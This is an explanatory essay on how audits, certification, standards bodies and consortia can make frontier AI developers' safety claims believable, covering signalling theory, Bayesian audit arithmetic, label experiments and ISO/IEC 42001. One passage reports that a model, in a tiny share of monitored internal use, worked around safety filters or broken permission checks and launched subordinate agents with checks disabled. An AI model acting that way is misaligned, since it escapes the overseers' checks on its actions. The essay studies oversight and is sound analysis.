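# Standards bodies, industry consortia and the credibility of AI safety claims

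## AI safety claims and the bodies that can vouch for them

An AI safety claim is a developer's statement that a model, a safeguard or the company's own conduct meets some level of safety. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish such claims with their major releases. They also make commitments, which are public promises about what they will do. Outsiders can rarely check either. In older industries, several kinds of organisation do much of that checking. Standards bodies write requirements, auditors and certifiers test products and companies against them, and industry consortia and self-regulatory organisations agree rules for their members. A similar system is now developing for AI. It can add credibility, which is how much more a well-informed outsider should believe a claim because somebody made it or vouched for it.

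A recent release shows how hard it is for outsiders to check a developer's safety claims. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are one underlying model with two sets of safeguards. Fable has strong protections against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), those protections allow the company to offer it to all users. Anyone can try Fable and see how it behaves, but hardly anyone outside the company can try the model with its protections off, read the test logs or question the staff who ran the tests. Developers publish a good deal about their pre-release testing in documents called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, runs to more than 200 pages, but Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in it in-house.

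### Four kinds of claim

Calling a model "safe to release" combines claims about what the model can do, how well its safeguards work, how the company runs itself and what the company will do later. These claims require quite different evidence.

One capability claim is Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5.1 falls short of a threshold called CB-2. A model would cross this threshold if it could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic holds this judgement "with some uncertainty", and the results show why. Experts rated the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means insight comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists rated the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. In a separate exercise on defending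 a crop against an engineered pathogen, graders could not reliably tell the work of generalist biologists using the model from that of teams with plant-disease specialists.

Someone has to decide whether results like these cross a threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the November model had not reached CB-2 either, but asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold. Graders of the November exercise estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier Anthropic model. An outsider cannot judge whether 15 days is a lot without a threshold fixed in advance. Checking a capability claim therefore requires prior agreement on that threshold, as well as experts in the dangerous field and access to the model with its safeguards off.

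OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability under its own framework. Given suitable tools, the model can find unknown security holes and work out how to use them against many well-defended targets without step-by-step direction. OpenAI released it with significantly strengthened protections, so the case for release depends heavily on those protections working.

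Testers can check a model's safeguards by trying to get past them, and a technique that succeeds is called a jailbreak. Anthropic reported that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. The strength of that finding depends on who searched, for how long and with what knowledge of the defences. Such findings also go out of date as safeguards change. Anthropic had adjusted the filters since Fable 5 to block fewer harmless requests, so an outsider could learn only a limited amount about the new filters from a test of the old ones.

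Claims about how a company runs itself are the hardest for the public to check. The Mythos 5.1 system card reports that, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored from internal use, the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, or launched subordinate agents with the checks disabled. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), an August document covering all the company's models, has sections on this monitoring, the review of models before internal deployment, and the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). How reassuring the 0.01% figure is depends on how well the monitoring works. A checker would want to know how much internal use the monitors cover, and might plant some known violations to see how many they catch. This requires logs, interviews with staff and probably time on the premises, and can't be done by experimenting with the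 public product.

Some safety claims are commitments about what a company will do. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a framework for catastrophic risks, Anthropic commits to regularly evaluating its models against risk thresholds and publishing the findings. Outsiders can't test such a promise when it is made. They can only keep a dated copy and later compare it with what the company does. They need the dated copy because companies revise their commitments. Anthropic's August risk report lists changes to the policy since the previous report, including updated thresholds for automated AI research and novel weapons. Whoever checks a commitment may have to decide whether a company that rewrote it has kept it.

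*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation, which means measuring or characterising a system or an organisation, from verification, which means confirming whether a specific claim or commitment is true. Capabilities and safeguards mostly call for evaluation, while promises mostly call for verification. An organisation could be good at one and poor at the other.

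### Why the developer's word is not enough

Frontier AI has a wide information asymmetry, which is economists' term for one party to a dealing knowing much more than the other. The gap can persist even after an outsider gets inside access. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, spent part of autumn 2026 assessing how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It saw a private version of the August risk report and much other non-public data, and it could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That is a respectable reason, but readers cannot check it because they cannot see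 what was removed.

The commentator Markus Brinsa (2026) compared the two versions of the report in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had significantly sped up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, its central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

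The public sentence was accurate, but the factor of 2 matters because in September Anthropic gave the absence of a sustained, AI-driven doubling as one of two reasons for placing Mythos 5.1 below its risk threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public version gave readers little indication of how close the judgment was.

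The information asymmetry matters more because frontier developers, the better-informed party, have a large stake in whether their systems are judged safe. Brundage and colleagues describe a conflict of interest in which a company competing on capability, speed and market position also decides when its own system is too risky to release, and its safety teams can come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early. An honest company can also be wrong, because close-knit teams talk themselves out of doubts and developers have a limited view of how outsiders will use what they build. These problems hurt careful firms too, since a careless competitor can make much the same claims more cheaply.

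### Trust and trustworthiness

In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a 2009 lecture, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that the practical aim should be to trust the trustworthy and refuse trust to the untrustworthy. On this view, outside checks on AI safety claims should not aim simply to produce more trust, a goal O'Neill called "misconceived" in a later talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*. Trust is something other people give or withhold, while trustworthiness belongs to the person or institution they are judging and is shown by evidence of honesty, competence, reliability and motivation. People can misplace both trust and distrust. Supposedly canny professionals handed billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, while some parents refused the MMR vaccine and exposed their children to measles.

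By this measure, an auditor does as good a job by lowering confidence in a weak safety claim as by raising confidence in a strong one. O'Neill holds that an audit that encourages trust in the untrustworthy is not worth having.

O'Neill also argues that people seldom need to judge an entire profession or institution. They usually need to judge one claim or commitment, such as whether A's account of a car accident is true or whether B will pay for the damage. Similarly, a developer might deserve belief about its biology tests but doubt about its internal monitoring. Even this narrower judgment is hard, because the untrustworthy have to hide that they are. When accountability systems such as audit work, they give institutions a reason to behave well and give everyone else indirect evidence about whether they did.

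The evidence is often no use to the people who need it. O'Neill points out that polls generally showed public trust falling over the same decades in which institutions kept adding accountability measures. Part of the explanation offered is that much of the resulting information is unintelligible to non-experts, like medical consent forms that patients sign without understanding. A 200-page system card may be similarly hard for them to follow. Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone cannot produce well-calibrated trust in frontier AI, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret.

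If both arguments are right, most people will never weigh the evidence about a model themselves. They can still judge the assessor by asking who paid it, what it saw, and whether the developer could cut its findings. METR's redaction notice helps them do this because it at least tells readers that the evidence they cannot see was most of what persuaded METR.

### From standard to accreditation

Standards writers classify checks by who does them. In first-party checking, the maker tests its own product. In second-party checking, a customer, or someone acting for the customer, tests it. In third-party checking, the tester is neither the maker nor a customer. A bicycle helmet on sale in the European Union may go through all three.

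Checking a safety claim starts with a standard, a published document of requirements and methods. The European standard for bicycle helmets is EN 1078. In its best-known test, a laboratory fits the helmet to a dummy head with a sensor inside and drops it onto a flat anvil, which it hits at about 5.4 metres per second. The helmet passes if the head's deceleration stays within 250 times the acceleration due to gravity. The manufacturer can run this test itself, and a retail chain placing a large order might repeat it on a few samples. EU law also requires a third party, an independent body that examines the design and a sample and, if they meet the requirements, issues a certificate saying so. A check on an organisation is usually called an audit. If a helmet maker wants a certificate for how it manages quality in its factory, an auditor reads its records and interviews its staff.

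Somebody must also check the certifier. Accreditation is formal recognition that a laboratory, auditor or certifier is competent and impartial. In Europe, each country has a national body that grants it. These bodies evaluate one another, and the checks end there. Penalties come instead from the certifier, which can withdraw its certificate, and from public authorities, which can order unsafe helmets off the market.

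A bicycle helmet's certificate is evidence that a sample met EN 1078, and the certifier's accreditation is evidence that the certifier is competent. Neither is evidence that the standard's impact acceleration limit of 250 g is the right one, though a cyclist may assume that the certificate is.

In *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, puts the burden of proof on the companies releasing AI systems. NTIA says that an independent evaluation must come before any certificate, and that a rigorous voluntary scheme could help buyers navigate the market. Compulsory certification before release amounts to licensing, which several commenters told the agency would entrench the large companies already in the market. Others, including OpenAI, supported licensing for the most capable models.

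### The bodies around frontier AI

Brundage and colleagues observe that AI systems get less rigorous third-party scrutiny than ordinary consumer products. But most of the organisations that would provide that scrutiny already exist.

Several of these bodies write rules or methods. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization in Geneva, publishes standards that national standards bodies agree on, including one on how an organisation should manage AI. CEN-CENELEC, a pair of European standards bodies, is writing standards to support the EU's AI Act. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, publishes measurement methods and voluntary guidance. Companies also agree on norms through the Frontier Model Forum, a consortium of frontier AI developers, and build shared tests through MLCommons, a broader consortium that includes academics.

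Fewer organisations check safety claims. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute test frontier models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that the two have found safety problems that developers then fixed. METR is the best-known private example. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot assessment behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

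A third-party checker may not be free to speak. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review, though it redacted nothing. Developers have access but lack independence, while most outsiders are independent but lack access.

Oversight of the auditors themselves is the least developed function. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors and above it an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the accountants of US listed companies. This body would be a nonprofit with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. The comparison with helmets is weaker here because a helmet stays the same after it leaves the laboratory, whereas an audit conclusion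 about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes the model or the software around it. An accreditor would therefore have to judge whether auditors can keep up with those changes, as well as whether they can test.

The penalties private bodies can impose are mostly mild. A certifier can withdraw a certificate, a consortium can expel a member and an evaluator can publish an unflattering report. Heavier penalties require a government power that takes effect when private rules fail. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's AI Act both provide for fines. A self-regulatory body for frontier AI, of the kind under discussion in 2026, would both write and enforce the rules.

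## Why an outside voucher can make a claim more believable

An audit report or certificate helps an outsider tell careful developers from careless ones only if the careless ones would have more trouble getting it. The same goes for what developers write about themselves. Any company can write that it takes safety seriously, so a reader learns almost nothing from finding that claim on a company's website.

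### Costly signals and binding promises

The economist Michael Spence worked out this logic in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), using education as the example. Employers can see whether an applicant has a degree but not how able the applicant is. Suppose able people find studying easier, and graduates earn enough extra to make a degree worthwhile for able people but not for others. Employers can then infer ability from the degree, even if the course taught nothing useful.

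For AI developers, let B be what a company gains when outsiders believe it is careful. A signal separates the two kinds of company if

cost to a careful developer < B < cost to a careless developer.

Expense alone is not enough. A full-page advertisement about safety costs both companies the same. Opening internal monitoring logs to an auditor probably doesn't, because a careless developer also has to worry about what the auditor will find. Suppose this costs a careful developer $10 million in staff time and a careless one $80 million, mostly to repair its monitoring first. If outsiders' belief is worth $50 million, only the careful developer opens its logs. If a large government contract raises the value to $100 million, both do, and the signal no longer separates them. (That isn't all bad, since the careless developer has now repaired its monitoring.)

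In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling explained that a promise is believable when the person making it would lose by breaking it, and that people can deliberately put themselves in that position. One of his examples is that companies benefit from being open to lawsuits. A company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money, because lenders would have no way to make it repay.

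Many AI safety commitments look weak by this test, since a developer that can rewrite its own policy has given up very little. It could give up more by signing a contract that grants an auditor several years of access and the right to publish whatever it finds. METR lacked that right when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report, because Anthropic held a veto over publication. When a developer holds a veto, readers can't know whether it blocked other reviews.

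### How far a pass should move belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much an audit is worth. Suppose an outsider thinks a developer is careful with probability 0.6. A strict auditor passes 95% of careful developers and 20% of careless ones. After a pass, the outsider should believe that the developer is careful with probability

P(careful | pass) = P(pass | careful) × P(careful) ÷ [P(pass | careful) × P(careful) + P(pass | careless) × P(careless)].

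With the numbers filled in, the probability that a developer who passes is careful is (0.95 × 0.6) ÷ (0.95 × 0.6 + 0.20 × 0.4) = 0.57 ÷ 0.65, or about 88%. Suppose there are 1,000 developers, 600 of them careful. The auditor passes 570 of the careful developers and 80 of the 400 careless ones, so 570 of the 650 passes go to careful developers.

A lax auditor might also pass 95% of careful developers but let through 70% of careless ones. A pass would then raise belief only to 0.57 ÷ (0.57 + 0.28), or 67%. The difference comes entirely from how often each auditor passes careless developers. Outsiders seldom know this, and the two certificates might look identical. A high overall pass rate doesn't show that an auditor is lax, because most of its clients could be careful. A better check would be to give auditors some cases with known flaws and count how many they catch.

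A developer can also weaken a strict audit by choosing what to publish. Suppose it hires two strict auditors, who work independently, and publishes a pass if it gets at least one. A careless developer fails both audits with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so it has a pass to publish 36% of the time. A careful developer fails both with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, so it has one 99.75% of the time. After a published pass, the probability that the developer is careful is (0.9975 × 0.6) ÷ (0.9975 × 0.6 + 0.36 × 0.4), or about 81%. An outsider who doesn't know about the extra audit will overestimate this probability at 88%.

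| What the developer publishes | Chance if careful | Chance if careless | Belief afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A pass from its only auditor, who is strict | 95% | 20% | 88% |
| A pass from its only auditor, who is lax | 95% | 70% | 67% |
| A pass from at least one of two strict auditors | 99.75% | 36% | 81% |
| A pass from at least one of five strict auditors | almost 100% | 67% | 69% |
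| Passes from both of two strict auditors | 90.25% | 4% | 97% |

If a developer gets five tries, a pass from a strict auditor is barely stronger evidence than a pass from a lax one. When a developer has to show passes from both of its auditors, the second audit helps outsiders a great deal. This all assumes that auditors make mistakes independently. Two auditors who run the same tests may well miss the same flaws, in which case a second pass adds little.

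A failed audit should lower the outsider's belief that a developer is careful from 60% to about 9%. The strict auditor fails 30 of the 600 careful developers and 320 of the 400 careless ones, so only 30 of the 350 that fail are careful. Before the audit, the outsider expects a 65% chance of ending at 88% and a 35% chance of ending at 9%, for a weighted average of 60%. The average equals the starting belief for any audit, provided that the outsider knows the error rates and sees the result either way. Such an audit therefore can't be expected to raise confidence in developers overall. It shifts confidence from careless developers to careful ones, which is roughly what O'Neill wants.

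Developers would prefer to hide failed audits. If everyone knows that an audit took place, they can infer from a developer's silence that it failed. But suppose half of all developers never ask for an audit, for reasons that have nothing to do with safety. The silent group then contains 315 careful developers and 360 careless ones, so an observer should put the chance that a silent developer is careful at 47%, compared with 9% if the failure were known. Stahl and Strausz (2017) point out that when sellers decide whether to seek a certificate, a missing one suggests that the seller has something to conceal. When buyers commission the check, its absence reveals nothing about the product.

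### What a certifier chooses to reveal

These calculations treat the auditors' behaviour as fixed. Real certifiers choose their own rules, and a profitable rule may give buyers very little information. In *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, the economist Alessandro Lizzeri (1999) studied a market with a single certifier. Sellers can't change the quality of their product, but they know what it is and buyers don't. The certifier can discover the quality, and it announces in advance what it will charge and what it will publish. Buyers know this rule and draw sensible conclusions from it.

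Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and buyers will pay whatever they expect a product to be worth. With no certifier, every product sells for 50. Now a certifier gives a certificate to any seller who pays a fee just under 50. If buyers assume that any product without a certificate is worthless, every seller will pay. Certified products still sell for 50, so buyers learn nothing about quality, and the certifier takes almost all of the sellers' income.

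The certifier would earn far less if it published exact scores. Its best fee would be 25, and only sellers with a quality above 50 would pay it, because buyers would offer 25, the average quality of the rest, for a product without a score. The certifier would collect an average of 12.5 per seller in the market, compared with nearly 50 if it revealed nothing.

Lizzeri shows that, in a class of markets like this, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard. Competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure.

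The assumption of fixed quality fits AI safety worst, because developers can choose to test a model more or guard it better. A follow-up paper, Albano and Lizzeri's *A monopolistic market for certification* (1997), lets producers choose their quality and finds that how much information a certifier discloses strongly affects their choice. If everyone who paid got a certificate, nobody would have a reason to spend money on improving quality to earn one. METR, as a nonprofit, also has less reason than Lizzeri's certifier to maximise fees. The result is more relevant to a future in which one commercial certifier has a monopoly on AI safety certificates.

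A certifier that reports only a pass or fail isn't necessarily exploiting its position. *Coarse Grades*, another paper on certification, notes that certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratory, which tests electrical goods, typically keep exact results confidential. It also compares America's voluntary Energy Star label, which shows only that an appliance has met a standard, with the compulsory EnergyGuide label, which gives figures for energy consumption and cost. When certification is voluntary, a company expecting a mediocre score may avoid a scheme that publishes exact grades but join one that reports only a pass, so coarser grades can leave the public better informed. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2022) similarly found that a regulator seeking maximum transparency would choose a less precise test than a profit-seeking certifier would. A government that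 wants exact scores for AI models may therefore have to make the tests compulsory.

### Choosing among certifiers

Competition among certifiers may lead them to disclose more than a monopolist would, but it also lets developers pick a certifier they like. Lerner and Tirole (2006) analyse that choice in *A Model of Forum Shopping*. In their model, a sponsor, such as a company with a new technology, picks a certifier to vouch for the technology so that users will adopt it. Certifiers differ in how much they favour sponsors over users. Those more sympathetic to sponsors endorse more readily, so users give their endorsements less weight. The sponsor therefore wants the certifier most sympathetic to it among those users will still believe.

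The same trade-off appears in the audit example. Suppose a customer will buy only from a developer it thinks is at least 75% likely to be careful. If the customer initially puts that likelihood at 60%, the developer needs the strict auditor, because a pass from the lax one raises it to only 67%. A developer that starts at 70% reaches 76% with a pass from the lax auditor. It will choose the lax auditor, since it is at least as likely to pass there as with the strict one.

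A friendly certifier can be a sign that the product was strong to begin with. Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2005), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, tested this on bodies that set technical standards. They found that higher-quality standards tended to go through bodies friendlier to sponsors. Those bodies also demanded fewer concessions from sponsors, which fits the theory, since a weaker proposal has to offer users more. An earlier version of the model, by Lerner and Tirole, suggests that regulating sponsors' choice of body may do no good. In that model, regulation couldn't improve on sponsors' own choices for mildly attractive standards, and partial regulation made society worse off for attractive ones.

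It would be rash to carry that conclusion over to frontier AI. The pressure on the sponsor comes from users, who refuse to adopt something if the endorsement isn't good enough. A company buying access to an AI model mostly cares whether the model works for the company. If somebody else uses the same model to make a weapon, most of the victims will be people who never bought anything and had no say in the choice of auditor. Customers may be perfectly satisfied with a certifier that checks reliability thoroughly and weapons risks hardly at all. (How auditors' pay affects their findings is a separate matter, with its own evidence.)

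### One company's failure and the whole industry's name

A certificate covers one company or product, but outsiders often judge AI developers as a group. If one developer's model helped somebody carry out an attack, customers and legislators might well turn against the others too. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1996) provides the standard model of such shared reputations. It describes groups of people, such as a country's officials or a firm's workers, so applying it to companies in an industry extends the original model.

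In the model, outsiders see each member's record imperfectly, so they also rely on what they know about the group. The group's reputation would be irrelevant if outsiders saw every record perfectly, and no member would have a reason to protect it if they saw nothing at all.

In the version about a firm, some workers always do good work, some never do, and opportunists do whatever pays. Good work costs an opportunist an effort worth G in each period. Customers see only the firm's average quality, but the firm sometimes catches a worker who has done bad work, and fires them. An opportunist in a firm with a good name will do good work if

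G ÷ (1 − δ) < δ × p × Z.

The left side is the total cost of making the effort in every period, with future periods discounted by a factor δ. On the right, p is what the worker earns per period, and δ × Z is the amount of employment, also discounted, that a habitual shirker can expect to lose by being fired. Customers pay less to a firm with a bad name, so p is lower there, and the same worker may no longer gain by working well. Two firms that hire from the same pool of people can therefore settle into opposite work habits, which then sustain each firm's reputation.

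A bad reputation can also outlast the people who earned it. In Tirole's model of corruption, a brief rise in the gains from cheating can leave a society permanently corrupt. People who cheated already have bad records and little left to lose by cheating again. Newcomers come under the same suspicion, so they gain little from honesty and start cheating too. A one-off crackdown doesn't undo this. Tirole presents this as an example, not a general law, but it does suggest that an industry should worry more about its first scandal than about later ones.

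Shared blame gives companies a reason to agree on common rules and a reason to leave the effort to others. Suppose there are five developers, and a serious incident at any one of them costs the industry $10 billion in lost business, spread equally. Each can prevent its own incident by spending $3 billion. A developer acting alone won't do it, because its share of the damage is only $2 billion. If all five spend the money, each pays $3 billion and avoids $10 billion in losses, its share of the damage from five incidents. But any one developer would do better by letting the other four pay.

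An agreement among the five therefore needs some way to punish a company that breaks it. The firm in Tirole's analysis can fire people, and he notes that the analysis applies to any group that chooses its members and can freely exclude them. An industry consortium can expel a developer, but it can't take that developer's models off the market, and the public may keep blaming the remaining members for what the expelled one does. Chemical companies and US nuclear operators adopted joint safety programmes with this problem in mind after disasters at single plants.

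Outside audits can make each company's record easier to see. Careful developers then have less to fear from a careless one, which bears more of the consequences of its own failures.

### How people respond to labels

The theory assumes that outsiders know how strict a certifier is and reason correctly about it, but most people will see only a logo. Researchers have run several experiments on how people react to AI labels, nearly all with imaginary products.

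In an early study, *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) surveyed 302 people in Switzerland, matched to the census for age and gender. Each participant chose one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, and one low-stakes use, such as music recommendations. They rated their trust in each from 0 to 100, saw a real Swiss label for digital services, and then rated the same AI again, assuming it had earned the label. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 in the high-stakes cases and from 67 to 73 in the low-stakes ones. Even with the label, average trust in high-stakes uses remained lower than trust in low-stakes uses without it. The study had no comparison group that gave two ratings without seeing a label, so some of the rise may come from participants guessing what the researchers hoped to find.

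*Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) avoided that weakness by comparing separate groups. Its three experiments had 128, 232 and 846 participants. In the largest, a broadly representative sample of the UK population rated fictional systems on a seven-point scale. Confidence in a system's competence averaged 5.06 with a label and 4.27 without. The label had about the same effect whether the system screened job applicants or recommended songs. It also raised agreement with statements such as "MyJob cares about my well-being" (MyJob was the software that sorted job applications). The unlabelled systems came with a note that they had not received a certificate, which may have widened the gap.

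Seeing a label on one system made people rate a different, unlabelled system as less competent, at 3.92 against 4.21 among people who had seen no label. The lower rating is fair if the unlabelled system failed its audit, but less so if it comes from a small company that couldn't afford one.

Other results are less favourable to labels. In a preregistered online study, Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (*In seal we trust?*, 2024) found that seals generally made no difference to trust in AI systems, raising it only among participants who trusted the institution behind the seal. The results may differ partly because the three experiments by de Almeida and colleagues described the issuer favourably, as a specialised foundation with a panel of experts.

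People also have views about who the issuer should be. Scharowski and colleagues also interviewed 12 people, who stressed that auditors should have no financial ties to the companies they assess. One suggested a nongovernmental organisation. Interviewees in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a study of AI labelling, had mixed feelings about companies certifying themselves, and one wanted a central scheme to stop everyone inventing their own label.

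People trust some governments more than others to regulate AI. The Pew Research Center surveyed more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries for *How People Around the World View AI* (2025). In the median country, 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. Trusting a regulator isn't quite the same as trusting a certifier, but many people abroad would probably doubt an American government seal, however strict the testing behind it.

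Most of these experiments also stop before anyone has used the product. A review by Everett, Claessens and colleagues distinguishes trust from trusting behaviour, which is what people do with an AI. Questionnaire ratings measure only trust. *Certified But Imperfect* reports an experiment in which people did use the system. According to OwnYourAI's summary, 644 participants worked with an AI that identified bacterial infestations. Before using it, people trusted a certified system a little more than an uncertified one (an average rating of 3.53 against 3.19) and were slightly less vigilant. Afterwards the certificate had no direct effect on trust, which depended mainly on how reliable the AI had been. People were more disappointed when a certified system performed badly than when an uncertified one did, and this lowered their trust.

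Users can see the mistakes that kind of tool makes, so experience could correct a misleading label on it. Experience would be much less likely to correct a false claim that a frontier model can't help someone build a biological weapon, because almost no user will ever test the claim and the first clear evidence against it might be an attack.

### A label can raise trust without tracking safety

None of these findings shows that a label is accurate. Pfeuffer (2026) demonstrates this most clearly in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*. She showed 100 German speakers pictures of invented smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a traffic-light label for low, intermediate or high trustworthiness. A computer assigned the labels at random, and the products had no real features. Participants read that the label reflected seven European criteria for trustworthy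 AI, but not how those criteria were scored or combined. They trusted products with higher ratings more, were more willing to use them and would pay more for them.

Participants who scored higher on an AI literacy questionnaire reacted more strongly to the labels, trusting products with a green light more and those with a red light less. That would be sensible if the labels were accurate. People also rated unlabelled products about the same as those with a yellow light, so if the scheme were voluntary, a company that expected a red light would do better to have no label. In the audit example, too, saying nothing about an audit looked much better than failing one.

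Under Bayes' rule, a label's value as evidence depends on how often safe products get it and how often unsafe ones do. Measuring those rates requires comparing labelled and unlabelled products on an independent record of what went wrong, which an experiment on trust can't do. The economist Benjamin Edelman made this comparison for websites in *Adverse Selection in Online Trust Certifications* (2011), using separate data on which sites were safe. Sites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. TRUSTe did little checking, and dubious sites had the most to gain from a seal. A visitor who understood this would have trusted a site less if it had the seal.

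## How AI safety standards are written and what a certificate proves

TRUSTe's seals misled people because TRUSTe did little checking. Even when the checking is sound, a certificate can mislead people who assume the standard behind it covers more than it does. Several frontier developers now hold certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on how an organisation should manage its AI work. ISO publishes it with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its counterpart for electrical technology, and their joint committee on AI, SC 42, wrote it.

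### From proposal to publication

The members of SC 42 are national standards bodies, such as BSI for Britain and ANSI for the United States. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 people who write, use or compete with AI standards. The paper puts the committee's membership at 45 participating countries and 25 observers.

A new standard usually starts with a proposal from one of these national bodies. It goes ahead if enough members vote for it and at least five promise to supply experts. The experts form a working group and write a draft, and the national bodies comment on it, often more than once. Each national body decides its position in a committee of local companies, academics and officials. Once the text is settled, the members vote on it as a draft international standard. If they approve it but want technical changes, a corrected version goes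 to a final yes-or-no vote before ISO publishes it.

ISO describes all this as consensus, meaning that no important group still firmly opposes a substantial part of the text. This is much less than unanimity. Under the voting rules, each country has one vote, and a draft needs approval from two-thirds of the participating members that vote, with no more than a quarter of all votes against. Abstentions don't count. If all 45 participating members vote and nobody else does, 12 of them can block a draft. If 15 abstain, eight can. Roberts and Ziosi heard that members from the Global South often abstain because they have taken less part in the discussions.

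ISO standards take 18, 24 or 36 months to develop. Quicker routes exist, including one that lets an outside organisation submit a finished specification to ISO and IEC for approval. Roberts and Ziosi warn that the quicker routes involve less rigorous scrutiny, which raises the risk of corporate capture, and are still slow compared with the pace of AI development.

### Who attends and who pays

ISO doesn't pay the experts who write its standards, so they work on their employers' time or their own. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that large technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Another estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process, about as long as the fastest standards take to write.

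Large companies can also place staff on several national committees at once, which some interviewees described as a way to influence the international vote. By the arithmetic above, a company with influence in eight countries could sometimes block a draft, though having an employee on a national committee does not give a company control of that committee's vote.

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI models rarely take part in writing standards, and interviewees named OpenAI as largely absent. Internet companies had to agree on protocols for their networks to connect, but a developer can sell an AI model without agreeing on anything with its rivals. So established technology companies have a lot of influence on AI standards, while some of the people who know most about frontier models aren't involved.

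Involving more people makes a standard more legitimate but usually slower to write. Some interviewees complained that participants who could attend only occasionally were replaced by newcomers, who reopened questions the group had almost settled.

### Processes, performance and test methods

The bicycle helmet standard contains a performance requirement, the limit of 250 g, and a test method, which specifies the dummy head, the anvil and the speed of impact. A process standard for a helmet factory would cover things like training staff and keeping records of faulty batches. A factory could follow it perfectly and still make bad helmets if the design was bad.

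For a frontier model, a performance requirement might be that safeguards block 99.9% of a set of dangerous requests. A test method would specify who tries to get past the safeguards, for how long and with what tools. A process standard would require the developer to run such a test before release, record the result and name the person who decides how to respond.

Performance requirements are the most useful to an outsider and the hardest to write, because they need both a trusted test and an agreed limit. *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack* (Yoo, 2026) lists performance requirements, transparent validation methods and acceptable levels of risk among the components of a good AI standard. Yoo thinks the acceptable level should be set by comparison with real-world alternatives, not zero risk. For biological weapons, that would mean comparing what a team could do using the new model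 with what the same team could do using textbooks, search engines and older models.

This comparison is sensible, but each new model raises the baseline for the next one. Ten releases in a row could each add an acceptable amount of risk and together add far more than anyone would have accepted in one step. A standard could avoid this by fixing the baseline at a particular date.

Process standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 avoid these arguments by letting each company set its own tests and limits. They also go out of date more slowly.

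### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, says it means a company must decide who is responsible for its AI, look for risks, keep records of its decisions, track how its systems perform and deal with problems as they arise. Oracle, which holds a certificate, describes the standard's structure as largely based on ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for managing information security. Both use a plan-do-check-act cycle. A developer might decide how it will test models for misuse (plan), run the tests before a release (do), have an internal auditor check whether the tests happened and worked (check), and fix what went wrong (act).

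The company must also assess how its AI could affect individuals and society. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality and the reporting of concerns. The company writes a statement of applicability, in which it lists the controls it uses and explains why it left out any others.

Private certifiers, not ISO, audit companies, normally in two stages. The auditors first read the company's documents to see whether it is ready, then interview staff and sample records to see whether people follow the procedures. Someone who didn't take part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate. It lasts three years, with a shorter audit at least once a year.

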